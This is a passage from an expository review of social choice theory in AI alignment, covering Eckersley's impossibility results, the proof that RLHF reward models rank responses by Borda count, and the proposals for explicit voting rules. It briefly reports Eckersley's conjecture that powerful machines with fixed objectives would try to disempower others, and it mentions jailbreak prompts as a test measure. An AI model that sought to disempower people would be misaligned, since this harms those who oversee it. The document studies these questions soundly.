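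The theorem is correct, but it casts doubt on this kind of Pareto-optimality as a standard of fairness. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because at least one of them has the wrong probabilities. The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". Over many decisions, people with poor information would lose nearly all their influence, even if their interests mattered as much as anyone else's.

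Critch and Russell were thinking more about bargaining than fairness. Critch, who had published an earlier version alone as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), wanted to help rival nations agree to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. It helps that both sides find the bet attractive beforehand. The theorem does not determine the starting weights, and it assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still do not want to revise their own. Critch and Russell hoped others would find more results in what they called "machine implementable social choice theory".

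### Objectives that cannot all hold

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, set Arrow's theorem aside. He thought that it resulted from two constraints that might not apply to AI. One was that preferences cannot be compared between people, and the other was that people must be given no reason to lie. Arrow assumed only the first, though the second is the best argument for his independence condition. The second may also apply to AI, because people who know that a machine is learning from them may still have reasons to mislead it.

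Peter Eckersley was more worried about conflicts between moral principles, which remain even if a machine knows everyone's utilities. He used theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations of different sizes. The simplest involves four populations like these:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people with excellent lives, at welfare 100 |
| B | The same 100 people at welfare 101, plus a million others at welfare 1 |
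| C | 1,000,100 people, all at welfare 2 |
| D | 1,000,100 people, all at welfare 3 |

In population A, everyone has an excellent life. Population B seems no worse, since the same people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. Population C seems at least as good as B, because it removes a great inequality and most people gain. Population D is better than C for everyone, but its people have lives barely worth living. Many people think A is at least as good as D, because no number of such lives can outweigh excellent ones. These four judgements form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can respect them all. Learning the ranking from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking.

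Eckersley's remedy was to make the machine uncertain about its objective. The machine can assign probabilities to several rankings, but each ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and the largest is at least 1/4. In a cycle of n judgements, at least one is violated with probability 1/n or more. If the machine instead leaves some comparisons open, it must leave at least two open, because any three of the judgements would determine the fourth comparison.

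Doyle and Wellman had considered the same solution for conflicting rules of thumb. In both cases, a machine that leaves a comparison open may still have to act. Eckersley suggested that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He conceded that such a machine would sometimes violate the principles, though it would not systematically favour one over the others. He also conjectured, without proof, that powerful machines with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them would almost always try to disempower others, while machines with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only agents that threatened a wide range of objectives.

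### Aligning to one person first

Most alignment research in this period started with the problem of aligning a machine with one person. Researchers reasoned that a machine that cannot follow one person's wishes cannot carry out a fair compromise between many, and that a method that works for one person should help with many. Critch and Russell themselves warned that aligning a machine with one person, or with a few who closely agree, was already very difficult. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants.

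Yudkowsky also favored delay because he thought arguing about values was more enjoyable than technical work and distracted people from it. Anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what CEV would produce first had to donate to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) follows the same order, explaining its proposal mostly with one person, Harriet, and her robot, Robbie, before turning to many people. Russell proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. If Robbie is loyal only to Harriet, he may delay a stranger's flight to free her evening. If he cares equally about everyone, he may leave her without dinner to help people in greater need abroad, and few customers would buy such a robot. Russell also discussed Harsanyi's theorem and the result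 about differing beliefs, and considered ignoring any wish to see others suffer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that people who defend alignment with human preferences have themselves recognised social choice as one of its problems.

Harriet's case shows a weakness in postponing the question. A machine that serves one person already affects others, so its designer has to decide how much weight to give their interests, even if the answer is none. One person can also have more than one set of wishes, as Baum's fast-driving environmentalist does, and choosing between them is a small aggregation problem.

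The most serious objection is that a technical method may settle moral questions before anyone asks them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the technical and moral parts of alignment are interrelated. For example, a method that trains a machine to maximise a total score suits utilitarian ethics better than an ethics of rights. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, similarly argue that when a model is trained on human judgements and the judges disagree, combining their judgements into one score fixes the trade-offs between their values and hides how this was done.

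Suppose a program collects 100 comparisons of two answers, and 60 favour the first. If they all come from one person, they suggest a slight preference with some inconsistency, so it is reasonable to treat the other 40 as noise and give that person the first answer. If they come from 100 people with firm views, the same approach amounts to majority rule, which nobody deliberately chose, and it gives 40 people an answer they reject.

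Starting with one person still makes sense for some problems, such as getting a machine to follow instructions or report its actions honestly. It is much harder to defend once developers train a single model on many people's judgements, because they are already aggregating those judgements.

Gabriel distinguished six things that a machine might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He argued for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than for first finding the true morality. People might find these principles in a doctrine they already share, such as human rights, by asking what they would choose without knowing their own position in society, or through voting and other methods from social choice theory. These approaches may lead to different principles, but each gives people a reason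 to accept its outcome, unlike a training procedure chosen for convenience.

### What later writers used

The few writers who used social choice theory in this period seldom built on each other's work. Eckersley, for example, cites neither Baum nor Prasad nor the theorem about differing beliefs. In 2024 Conitzer, Russell and several others noted in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) that few researchers had so far applied computational social choice to aligning modern AI. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), still found that alignment methods tended to rely on social aggregation "often implicitly or indirectly". (Kevin Baum is not the Baum who wrote about standing.)

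Gabriel's view of the problem has lasted better than most of the formal results. Halpern and colleagues also describe alignment as a search for fair principles that take account of people's different values. But the main sections of their survey cover voting rules, near-duplicate answers and limited data, and not shifting weights or Eckersley's bound. This is partly because the earlier writers mostly imagined a future machine with access to people's beliefs, utilities or idealised wishes, whereas developers of language models usually have only a record of which of two answers somebody preferred.

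## The voting rule that reward-model training applies

Developers use such records for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that people marked as better. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that RLHF's training objectives apply particular voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's values.

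### From comparisons to scores

For a prompt x, a language model writes two or more responses. A person called an annotator compares them in pairs and marks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every response y a score r(x, y) that predicts these choices. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices like this:

P(y is preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

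The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If y⁺ is the response an annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, this means minimising the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

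where Σ adds up all the recorded comparisons.

In the last stage, developers tune the language model to produce responses with high scores. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability before tuning. The tuning maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values, so this term penalizes drift. A larger β makes the penalty weaker.

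Neither formula records who made a comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one underlying truth. That is reasonable for tasks on which people largely agree, but they clearly disagree on others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Anthropic's researchers observed high disagreement in a dataset they published in 2022.

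### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Under the model, odds multiply. If a is twice as likely as b to win their contest, and b is three times as likely as c to win theirs, then a must be six times as likely as c to win theirs.

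Real disagreements need not follow this pattern. Suppose Peter, Paul and James are three responses to one prompt, and the eleven voters are the annotators. They prefer Peter to Paul by 6 to 5 and Paul to James by 9 to 2, so the odds for Peter over James should be 6/5 × 9/2, or 5.4 to 1, but they are only 6 to 5. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, even though this profile has no Condorcet cycle. Nor can any set of scores reproduce a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates this with three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next by two to one. Scores would require the odds around the cycle to multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 8.

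The reward model therefore has to fit a compromise. If it is trained on unlimited comparisons, spread equally over all pairs, and can assign any score to each response, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count.

The proof is short. Where the loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. For a response y, that derivative is proportional to the sum, over all opponents z, of

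σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y is preferred to z)

which is the win rate that the scores predict minus the actual one. If the sum is zero, y's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The actual total is y's Borda count divided by the number of annotators.

It remains to show that a larger total means a higher score. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. Counting y as its own opponent adds σ(0) = ½ to every response's total, so it does not affect the order. The total for any response y is then f(r(y)), with the same f for every response. Since f always rises with t, the response with the larger Borda count must have the higher score.

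For the eleven annotators, the fitted scores are about 0.89 for Paul, 0.64 for Peter and 0 for James (only the differences matter). They predict these win rates:

| Comparison | Actual share of annotators | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Peter over Paul | 54.5% | 43.7% |
| Peter over James | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| Paul over James | 81.8% | 70.9% |

Peter's two win rates add up to about 109% in both columns, as the proof requires. But the scores rank Paul first, although Peter beats everyone, including Paul.

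Tuning can turn a small lead into a large one. Tuning a sufficiently flexible model multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the tuned model answers Paul 46% of the time, Peter 35% and James 19%. If β is 10, it answers Paul 93% of the time and Peter 7%.

Most of this theorem predates chatbots. According to Halpern and colleagues, the condition that predicted wins must match actual wins appears in Zermelo's 1929 paper. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) obtains the same equations by matching each option's expected average rank to its actual one, which amounts to matching Borda counts. Zermelo and several later authors assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues stated the link between Zermelo's method and Borda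 voting in nearly its present form. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and warned that annotators would have the same incentives to lie as voters under the Borda count.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from high school students applying to college. Most of the company's customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

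Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 50 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 9.2 units per student, but the response that omits the grant wins four out of five comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

The Borda count ignores how much someone needs a response because it uses percentiles. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is the share of other responses that an annotator likes less, averaged over annotators. This underweights a desperate need, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which the researchers consider a possible advantage. They also show that if disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response, as is usually assumed, the scores normally rank responses by average utility.

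They tested the theory on artificial data in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice the number for half the annotators and zero for the other half. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, so 1 is the best option on average, but its Borda count is only as high as that of 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

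Their other experiment used Anthropic's dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

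| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's result is expected if training merges two conflicting standards into one score. Other ways of averaging the standards could also give a rate in between, so the result is not specific evidence for the Borda count. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots tuned with them.

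As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each response. These ranges revealed the conflict without any record of which standard each annotator had used. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. When another version judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, it preferred the harmful response only 13.4% of the time, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%.

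### Cleaning the labels

If several annotators judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority verdict and discard the split as noise. For Peter, Paul and James, this leaves three labels: Peter over Paul, Peter over James and Paul over James. The proof still works, but each actual win rate is now either 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of majority contests it wins. The scores therefore follow the Copeland rule, and Peter comes first with two wins, ahead of Paul with one. (Peter's score would rise without limit because he never loses, but a small penalty on large scores prevents this without changing the order.)

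Discarding the split in votes as noise changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, and in this example it also changes the winner. Paul's 9–2 majority over James then counts the same as each of Peter's two 6–5 majorities. Developers who clean their data this way may not realize they have changed the rule.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend deliberately training on the majority verdict for each pair. They prove that this modified training respects unanimity and always puts a Condorcet winner first, provided that the annotators' rankings are complete. They also suggest why ordinary RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many of voting theory's conditions. Usually only one annotator labels each pair, because a second would double the cost. Every recorded win rate is therefore already 1 or 0, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons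 gets the highest score.

However, the "majority" in this result is a single person. Suppose a developer draws one of the eleven annotators at random for each of the three pairs. Paul wins both his comparisons with probability 5/11 × 9/11, or 37%, while Peter wins both of his with probability 6/11 × 6/11, or 30%. James wins both of his 8% of the time, and the remaining 25% of the time the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. So Peter comes first less often than Paul, even though a majority of annotators prefers Peter to each of the others.

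OpenAI's researchers instead asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks the whole batch, the scores for that prompt reproduce that person's ranking. But a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If a different person labels each of a thousand similar prompts, the scores probably again reflect the shares of annotators who prefer each response, as in the Borda count.

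Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour here "largely incidental". They also doubt that finding the right winner is enough for a model that answers the same question many times. They argue that if 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the model could give that answer 60% of the time. For larger sets of responses, they propose dividing annotators into groups whose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and averaging the groups' distributions. When every annotator has a strict ranking, this amounts to drawing one annotator at random and giving their favourite response. RLHF does not generally produce this distribution.

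### Which pairs developers sample

Paul's victory under the Borda count also depends on how often James appears. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score for RLHF as the probability that an annotator prefers a response to one drawn at random from the source of the comparisons. Paul leads because of his large majority over James, so if James makes up less than one seventh of the sampled responses, Peter overtakes Paul even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove this dependence.

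The sampled responses usually come from the language model itself, so the kinds of responses it tends to produce affect which one wins, especially if it produces many near-duplicates of one answer. A real reward model also cannot set each response's score independently, because it computes all the scores with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features cannot reproduce the Borda count in general. The theorem is therefore an idealised description of RLHF, and the ranking in a real system may differ.

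### Compromise and blandness

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a vote on colours to show what the Borda count favours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although a majority ranks blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but red is also a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Green's effect on the result is harder to defend. Everyone ranks green below red, yet if green is removed, blue beats red by 3 to 2.

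Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A response does well if most annotators prefer it to most of the alternatives, and worse if it divides them. Critics of the Borda count have long objected that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones that attract strong support and opposition. A cautious answer that everyone ranks second could beat a blunt one that half the annotators love and half hate. This could plausibly make a chatbot sound bland, but the theorem does not show how much of any real chatbot's blandness comes from the voting rule.

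The Borda count's tendency to favor compromise also does not guarantee protection for minorities. It helps them only if the sampled responses include an acceptable compromise, such as a brief mention of the Pell Grant that well-off students would not mind. If annotators see only one answer that mentions the grant and one that does not, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, and the low-income students are outvoted.

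## The argument that alignment should use social choice theory

If training on human feedback already works like a vote, developers could design the vote deliberately. Several researchers have argued since 2023 that they should. The fullest version of the case is by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Nine of the twelve had met in December 2023 at a three-day workshop in Berkeley on social choice and AI safety. Their argument comes down to four steps:

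1. People disagree about how models should behave, and not only because some of them are mistaken.
2. Training a model on their feedback combines these views, whether or not anyone chose how.
3. Social choice theory is the most developed study of how to combine views.
4. Developers should therefore choose the rule openly and with the theory's help.

### Disagreement and error

Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them are plainly wrong. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) give the example of people who often disagree when labeling blurred photographs of faces. Each photograph shows one person, and a program trained on clearer pictures can identify that person correctly. Two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy. No such test can settle whether a driverless car should protect younger people at the expense of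 older ones, and Schuster and Kilov think reasonable people can take either side.

The problem remains even with written guidelines, because they leave annotators a lot to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators with judges, who also have to apply general principles that conflict or are ambiguous. An annotator for a medical chatbot, for instance, may have to choose between reducing a patient's anxiety and describing a risk in full. The paper measures this discretion in two datasets, one of them Anthropic's, by inferring which principles annotators prioritize. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on findings that the principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial portion of labelled comparisons.

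This evidence shows how much discretion annotators have, but not that their values differ. Careful annotators might use their discretion in the same way, and a tired one might use it inconsistently. To distinguish differing values from noise, a developer would have to give the same comparisons to several people, then give them to the same people again some weeks later. If they repeated their own answers but contradicted each other, noise would be a poor explanation for the disagreement. Developers who collect only one label per comparison cannot make this check.

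The premise also applies to only some of what a model does. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has succeeded on tasks where annotators largely agree. The argument is about tasks where they disagree more, such as those involving politics, medical advice and offensive language.

### Combining views without deciding to

The second premise is harder to dispute, because a model that gives everyone the same answer always favours some annotators' views over others. Reward-model training follows the Borda count only under ideal conditions, and if nobody can say which rule it follows otherwise, that is a further reason to choose one.

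Developers also influence the result before training starts, through their choice of annotators. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reports that OpenAI restricted its annotators to people who agreed with its researchers' judgements, and that about half of them were from the Philippines and Bangladesh. Selecting annotators this way makes the data more consistent, but it does not resolve disagreement among the model's users.

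One way to avoid combining views is to build several models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. They point out that building separate models can divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may conflict.

### Mishra's impossibility argument

Abhilash Mishra used the theorems of Arrow and Sen to argue that alignment by democratic means faces fundamental limits. He concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model with RLHF while treating all annotators equally.

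If this means that no such rule exists, it does not follow. The Borda count treats all voters alike and escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, and training that follows the Borda count does the same. Conitzer and colleagues, who cite Mishra, describe this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow: if a rule combines rankings without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes, other alternatives must be able to affect how it ranks a pair. The ranking of two responses then depends on which others the developer happened to sample, a drawback that a developer can decide to accept.

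If Mishra's claim means only that several defensible rules exist and give different results, it is true, and an example is enough to show it. Conitzer and colleagues give one with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. The single transferable vote eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A rule called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B.

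In 1970 Sen published a proof that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. His example was a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prudish man would prefer nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides what he reads, the neighbour reads the book and the prude does not, although both would prefer the prude to read it instead of the neighbour.

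Mishra's example does not show this conflict. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. The first ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respect for individual rights would put "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", and that this leads to an inconsistency. But the two judgements are consistent, since the second annotator's ranking contains both. They also violate no unanimous preference, because the annotators agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist".

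Mishra concludes from the theorem that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences. But suppose every user of a chatbot controls a setting that allows or forbids explicit fiction. Everyone then gets their way in their own conversations. Two users with preferences like those in Sen's story would both rather swap settings, so the arrangement violates unanimity, but few people would see that as a reason to remove the setting.

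Mishra's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorems. He recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes how a model was made and tested, so that auditors can compare models. This is reasonable because different rules can give different results from the same feedback. He also recommends aligning models with particular groups or tasks instead of with everyone.

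### What the theory has to offer

The example of the 23 voters also shows a limit of the third premise. Developers can learn from social choice theory how each rule can go wrong, but not which rule to use. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26% of the first-place votes, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48%. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-identical options to be much more common among chatbot responses than among restaurants, and warn that the Borda count handles them badly.

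They also point out that averaging annotators' ratings rewards exaggeration, as building a library at the average address did, and that taking the median removes the incentive in both cases.

Social choice theory fits some parts of AI training poorly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that developers choose between settings of a model's many parameters, not between items on a short list. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model has to generalise to prompts, responses and people outside its data, and that a chatbot need not share the good properties of the reward model used to train it. These are reasons to extend the theory, but they also mean that developers cannot assume a textbook rule will keep its guarantees.

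### The questions and proposals from Berkeley

Conitzer and colleagues turn the general argument into questions that a developer would have to answer:

| Question | Answers they consider |
|---|---|
| Who gives feedback? | A representative sample of the people affected; elected representatives; delegates, who may delegate in turn |
| In what form? | Comparisons, approvals, full or partial rankings, ratings such as "between 7 and 9", comments in ordinary language |
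| What are the alternatives? | A few responses to a prompt; all possible responses; probability distributions over responses |
| By what rule? | One that returns a ranking, a single winner, several winners or a lottery |

They suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically, for example, would be natural and usable but uninformative. They propose using a language model to convert each person's free comments into ratings, because such comments are natural and informative but hard to train on directly.

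Their main proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, adds an explicit vote to RLHF. In one version, each member of a jury ranks every set of responses, a voting rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In the earlier example with eleven annotators, the developer would have chosen the rule that decides between Peter and Paul, and could explain that choice.

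In another version, a model learns to predict how a person with particular characteristics would rate a response. The developer constructs a sample of characteristics that represents everyone the system affects, predicts their ratings and combines them. Suppose 90% of the annotators are under 40 and rate a response 8 out of 10, while the older ones rate it 2. The average is 7.4. If only half the people affected are under 40, the average over a representative sample is 5, and a rule that uses the rating of the least satisfied group gives the response a 2.

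The simulated voters could also elect a response to each prompt, and the chatbot could learn to imitate the winners. More radically, the simulated voters could vote every time a user asks a question. With 20 candidate responses and 100 simulated voters, that would take 2,000 predicted ratings per answer. A voting rule with several winners could pick three responses and present them as a list of typical answers, which could include a minority view.

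Conitzer and colleagues sketched these ideas but did not test them. Some of them rely on predicting votes and so share a weakness of virtual democracy, which is that people cannot correct a model that misrepresents them. Predicting opinions from personal characteristics also risks stereotyping people, since those of the same age and background often disagree.

Proponents expect a principled procedure to be fairer, to answer factual questions more accurately, and to be more widely accepted. Students in Zurich rated equal shares as fairer after reading how it worked, which gives some support to the last claim. But that experiment was about a city budget, and a budget rule is much easier to explain than the training of a language model.

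### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that annotators don't usually report what they want for themselves. Developers ask them to judge how well a response follows instructions, or how harmful it is. Their answers are evidence about those qualities, so counting them as personal preferences in a vote can give the wrong result.

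For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. That doesn't settle whether the model should write them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. On questions of harm, the researchers would consider giving priority to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about it. If most annotators miss an antisemitic trope, giving every annotator's judgment equal weight teaches the model to overlook it too.

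Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with norms for its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what its user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and refuse to harm others. A driverless car would follow the rules of the road. They think that people can agree on a limited set of requirements more easily than on a scale for ranking all possible outcomes. If people cannot agree on norms for a system that has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own version. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system affects outsiders, but hope that people would still negotiate minimal safety standards.

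However, people who negotiate norms will sometimes need a way to settle disagreements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list social choice among the ideas their approach will require, along with game theory and bargaining theory. A veto for copyright holders is a voting rule, though one that treats people unequally.

Conitzer and colleagues had already allowed for much of this. They ask whether experienced annotators should count more than others, and they describe a system in which the voters are principles, much like the criteria in Doyle and Wellman's work. Annotators would explain their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately and then to combine the ratings.

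Halpern and colleagues reply to proposals that replace feedback with written principles, though not to Zhi-Xuan's paper in particular. They argue that a list of principles is itself the product of combining people's views, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

The objection does affect the choice of rule, because people's judgements about a standard are evidence of a right answer, while their personal wishes call for a compromise. If a dataset mixes the two, it is unclear whether a rule should look for a right answer or a compromise.

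### Fair processes and institutions

In 2020, Gabriel argued that alignment needs fair principles more than true ones. He developed this view with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), which criticises the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and Keeling consider this aim incomplete because it gives too little guidance to systems that serve many parties in different settings, and they think it fails to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes.

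This requires more than a rule with good formal properties. In the earlier example of the college chatbot, the low-income students lost information about the Pell Grant because other students outvoted them. They would hardly be satisfied to hear that the rule respected unanimity and treated all annotators alike. A vote could still be part of a fair process, but the organisers would also have to justify putting that question to a vote.

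Schuster and Kilov argue that people have reason to accept a decision they disagree with if it is probably correct, as with a surgeon's advice, or if it comes from a legitimate procedure, as with an election. In their view, RLHF, crowdsourcing and training on a written constitution meet neither condition on controversial moral questions, and letting the public contribute data does not make the result legitimate. The problem matters more as AI systems spread, because a fleet of self-driving cars that always protects its passengers shifts risk onto pedestrians everywhere, which no individual driver could do. Schuster and Kilov favor accountable institutions and democratic oversight instead.

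*Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argued that human societies align their members by using formal and informal institutions to settle which behaviour is acceptable, not by giving them all the same preferences or the average of everyone's. The speaker suggested that juries should oversee how models behave.

These objections count against a developer who claims that a better voting rule makes its model democratic, but less against the claim that an openly chosen rule is better than one nobody chose. Legislatures and juries need voting rules too, but no theorem about voting can establish that a company has the right to hold the vote.

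It is also not obvious that everyone should have a say. Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber compared giving the decisions to experts with giving them to everyone affected, according to CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They concluded that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually assume, and that neither approach is adequate alone.

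### Uptake by late 2026

The Berkeley workshop became a series called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI). It met in Detroit in May 2025 and was due to meet in Paris in February 2026. The next workshop is planned for February 2027 in Montréal, at the AI conference AAAI-27. The series' topics now include collective oversight of AI systems and rules for how these systems interact.

By June 2026 there were enough results for Halpern and colleagues to survey. The subject has also reached economists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes a section on social choice and whose preferences to use in RLHF.

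Descriptions of standard training have changed less. Mishra observed in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report a voting rule in the documents that accompany their models. In August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* still described RLHF as the standard approach and said that it does not directly address how to combine people's preferences. Some developers train only on majority verdicts, which in effect applies the Copeland rule, but according to Halpern and colleagues they do this to discard what they regard as noise.

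## Training objectives taken from social choice theory

Some researchers have gone beyond cleaning labels and built training methods that deliberately apply a voting rule. The most developed methods replace the Borda count with maximal lotteries. Others try to protect minorities or remove the incentive to lie. Most of the support for these methods comes from theorems, and the few tests on language models are small. None of this work names a commercial model trained this way, although Halpern and colleagues refer in passing to "deployed" Nash learning, the main method based on maximal lotteries.

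### A game between alternatives

A maximal lottery is the solution of a game. Two players each secretly name an alternative. The player whose alternative more voters prefer wins one point for every vote in the majority's margin, and the other player loses as many. Write M(a, b) for the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery that picks each alternative a with probability p(a) is maximal if, for every alternative b that the opponent might name,

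Σ p(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0

where Σ adds up all the alternatives a. A player who uses this lottery at least breaks even on average.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with three voters. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Suppose two players each name a colour, and the player whose colour most voters prefer wins. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so the game is the same as rock-paper-scissors. A player who always names red loses to one who names green. A player who names each colour at random a third of the time wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent, so the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third.

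If the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the thirteen-voter cycle, Peter gets 5/9 because Paul beats James by five votes and the three margins add up to nine. If there is a Condorcet winner, as in the eleven-voter profile, the lottery always picks it.

Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. Others rediscovered it under names such as "von Neumann winner". In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved that it is the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions restated for lotteries. *Jackpot!* gives this result as a reason to use the rule for alignment.

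### Nash learning and self-play
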